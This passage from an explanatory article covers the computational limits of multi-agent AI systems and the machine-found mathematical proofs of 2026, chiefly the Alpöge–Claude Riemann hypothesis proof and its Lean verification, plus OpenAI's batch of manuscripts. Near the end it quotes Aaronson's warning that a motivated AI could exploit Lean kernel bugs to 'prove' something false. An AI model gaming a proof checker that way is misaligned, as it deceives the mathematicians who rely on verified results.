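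A high score with a special harness may depend a lot on the people who designed the harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an earlier test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a handmade harness on a game the harness's designers knew, but zero on an unfamiliar game. The harness that preserved Astra's reasoning instead uses general features that OpenAI offers for any task.

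### Limits that remain

A system with many parts can do more work than a single model, but the extra work takes extra computation. Qiao and colleagues proved that an agent with memory and simple tools can simulate any Turing machine, using one cycle per machine step. The agent therefore needs about 2ⁿ cycles to run a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

If a system makes a polynomial number of calls to models or tools, and each call takes polynomial time, the whole computation takes polynomial time. Under the standard assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in NP, even with random choices, such a system cannot solve NP-hard problems exactly in all cases. A thousand agents do at most a thousand times as much work as one, which helps little when the work required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They may do much better by finding a more efficient method, if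 one exists.

Extra attempts help least when nobody can check the answers. No test suite can verify that a ten-year business strategy is sound, so a system has to rely on a judge, often another language model. Suppose the judge's scoring errors are as large as the real differences in quality between the candidates, and both follow a bell curve. On average, half of the winning strategy's apparent lead will be error, however many candidates the system generates. If the judge is a copy of the model that wrote the strategies, it may make the same errors about the market, and generating more strategies will not correct them.

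## What do the machine-found proofs of 2026 show about the limits?

Mathematics is a good place to test claims about what prediction-based systems cannot do, because AI systems found many new proofs in 2026 and a proof is much easier to check than a business strategy. Finding a proof can take centuries, but once someone has written it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a computer can check every step.

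### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … when *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, and Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it is zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2.

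The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. That value is calculated by giving each whole number *x* above 1 a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from this estimate by at most about √*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the count up to one million as 78,498 and the estimate as about 78,627. The difference is about 129, well below √*n* = 1,000.

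On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Their proof also covers the version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary paper. Few people had expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof.

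The argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. To limit the number *N* of solutions to an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial of degree *D* that is zero *m* times at every solution, as (*x* − 3)² is zero twice at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so *mN* ≤ *D*. If *D* is 1,200 and *m* is 10, for example, there are at most 120 solutions. His method doesn't apply directly to the Riemann hypothesis, because repeated zeros depend on derivatives and whole numbers have no derivatives.

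thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas from a toy problem and steered the work towards a setting where they might apply. This led to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, as a substitute for repeated zeros. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

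*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) credits Claude with the whole idea of the chain, but the passage that thezvi quotes credits it only with the chain's length. Alpöge warned in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his description of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

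### How people checked it

Lean checks proofs with a small program called a kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a full check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel and a second, independently written one both accepted the proof. The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, expressed "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement on 21 November (quoted in Mint, 2026).

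A bug in a kernel could let a false proof through, but the same bug is unlikely to occur in several kernels written separately. The code could also prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, the checkers confirmed that the theorem uses the definition already in Mathlib, and people read that definition.

Lean checks only the code, so an accompanying paper can differ from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid motion. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution.

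On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions of the Riemann proof. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and the other, which is more readable, has about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the 76,000-line version. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* ("AI proof code for the Riemann hypothesis slashed by 99.5%") reports that Claude wrote all the code under human direction. The original length is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the proof requires.

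People still only partly understand the argument. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements that it does not prove. By the end of November, two AI-assisted write-ups of 1,687 and 1,155 pages had appeared, but no one had completed an independent human review, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis shortened by 99.6%"). The hypothesis carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

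A rival claim involves Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on a more general version of the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* ("He worked on the proof for almost 12 years and planned another year") reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had found problems with the argument. A note on page 522 is a reminder to state and prove the main theorems. Masullo may still complete his proof, but it was not finished before Alpöge's.

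### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The Riemann proof is one result, and successes are more likely than failures to become news. OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a better idea of how often a model succeeds, although the reported numbers count different things. These figures come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*:

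| What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | roughly 4,000 |
| Manuscripts published | 722 |
| Families of related results | 372 |
| Main results with a Lean proof | about 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised | 14 |

A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of separate advances is closer to 372 than to 722. Understanding AI reports 706 results, which matches neither number, and doesn't explain the figure. OpenAI published about one family for every 11 problems. This is not an exact success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of those have no Lean proof.

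The three withdrawn manuscripts shared one mistake, a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in the other two. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the mistake in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Fakti.bg also reports that a company representative estimated that about half the results were published without full verification, which is roughly consistent with the 42%.

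One of the October results, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, is that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The error in estimating the number of primes up to *n* is therefore at most about *n*^(7/8), compared with *n*^(1/2) under the full hypothesis.

OpenAI has also claimed results in complexity theory. On 26 October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that for some fixed number *c* above 1, every method of deciding whether a formula with *n* variables and at most three parts per clause can be true needs at least about *c*ⁿ steps in the worst case. If the disproof is correct, then for every *c* above 1, some method takes fewer than about *c*ⁿ steps even in the worst case.

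The result could weaken the argument that more computing power hardly helps with hard problems. A thousand times more computing power adds only about 10 to the largest manageable *n* when the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ, but about 694 when it grows as 1.01ⁿ. However, a method with such slow growth may have so large a fixed overhead that nobody can use it. The result would also leave open whether P equals NP, because the number of steps could still grow faster than any polynomial. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could begin to examine it.

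### Which mathematics suits the models?

In August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers considered this question in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). He called the results extraordinarily impressive but did not think language models were better than all humans at every part of mathematics. If they were, he argued, they would already have produced many more results, because they work so fast.

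Gowers noticed that nearly all the famous problems the models had solved ended in a counterexample. A single object without a certain property refutes the claim that every object of its kind has it, while proving such a claim requires an argument that covers every case. He stressed that models could also find difficult proofs, and that the line between counterexamples and proofs is less clear than it seems. Ivan Vinogradov, for example, proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. One could rephrase this as a counterexample to a claim about all numbers, but nobody would naturally describe it that way.

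Gowers expected his observations to become outdated quickly, and they did when OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts less than two months later. The Riemann hypothesis was a clear exception to the pattern, because Alpöge and Claude proved a statement about infinitely many zeros instead of finding one off the critical line.

### What follows for the limits

None of these proofs contradicts a theorem about transformers or hard problems. The TC0 bound applies to a single pass through a transformer, and writing a long proof takes many passes. Results about NP-hard problems concern the worst case, and the Riemann hypothesis is only one case. As an example of a search worth trying if P equalled NP, Aaronson suggested looking for a formal proof of the hypothesis up to a billion lines long. Alpöge and Claude found a proof less than 2% of that length without a fast method for NP problems.

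The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the inference that a system built on prediction cannot produce new, long and correct reasoning. Claude's training data contained no finished proof to copy. The proof is also long. If each of the 76,000 lines in the short version had an independent 0.01% chance of an uncorrected mistake, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 0.05%. A system that checks its proof in Lean can avoid this accumulation of errors, because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again.

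Selective reporting does not weaken this conclusion, because one valid proof refutes the claim that such proofs are impossible. But it matters a great deal for estimating how often the models succeed. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude failed but still raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model did not solve.

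A test on problems chosen in advance avoids some of this difficulty. For a project called First Proof in February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own research, and OpenAI solved five, according to Harvey (2026) in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. But with only ten problems, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

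The Riemann proof is limited evidence of what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge, an expert in number theory, chose a promising approach. Many people who gave the same model the same problem would probably have got nowhere. OpenAI's results may be better evidence of what a model can do without guidance, since the company says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model.

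The October results appear to have taken little computing time. OpenAI puts the average at about three hours on ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If the failed attempts took as long, the total would be about 32 hours for each published family, which is still very little for a research result. A fair comparison would also include the time mathematicians spend checking and understanding the papers.

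The checker seems essential to the reliability of these results. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that people had retracted several AI results, but none with a Lean proof. On the day of the announcement, he bet that the Riemann proof would stand. But he also warned that Lean has had bugs, some of which once allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit such bugs to "prove" something false.

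Aaronson expects people to need years to explain the argument in their own terms. A model can't use Lean to check whether an explanation is clear, and the October manuscripts varied widely in clarity. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop and told reporters he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them.
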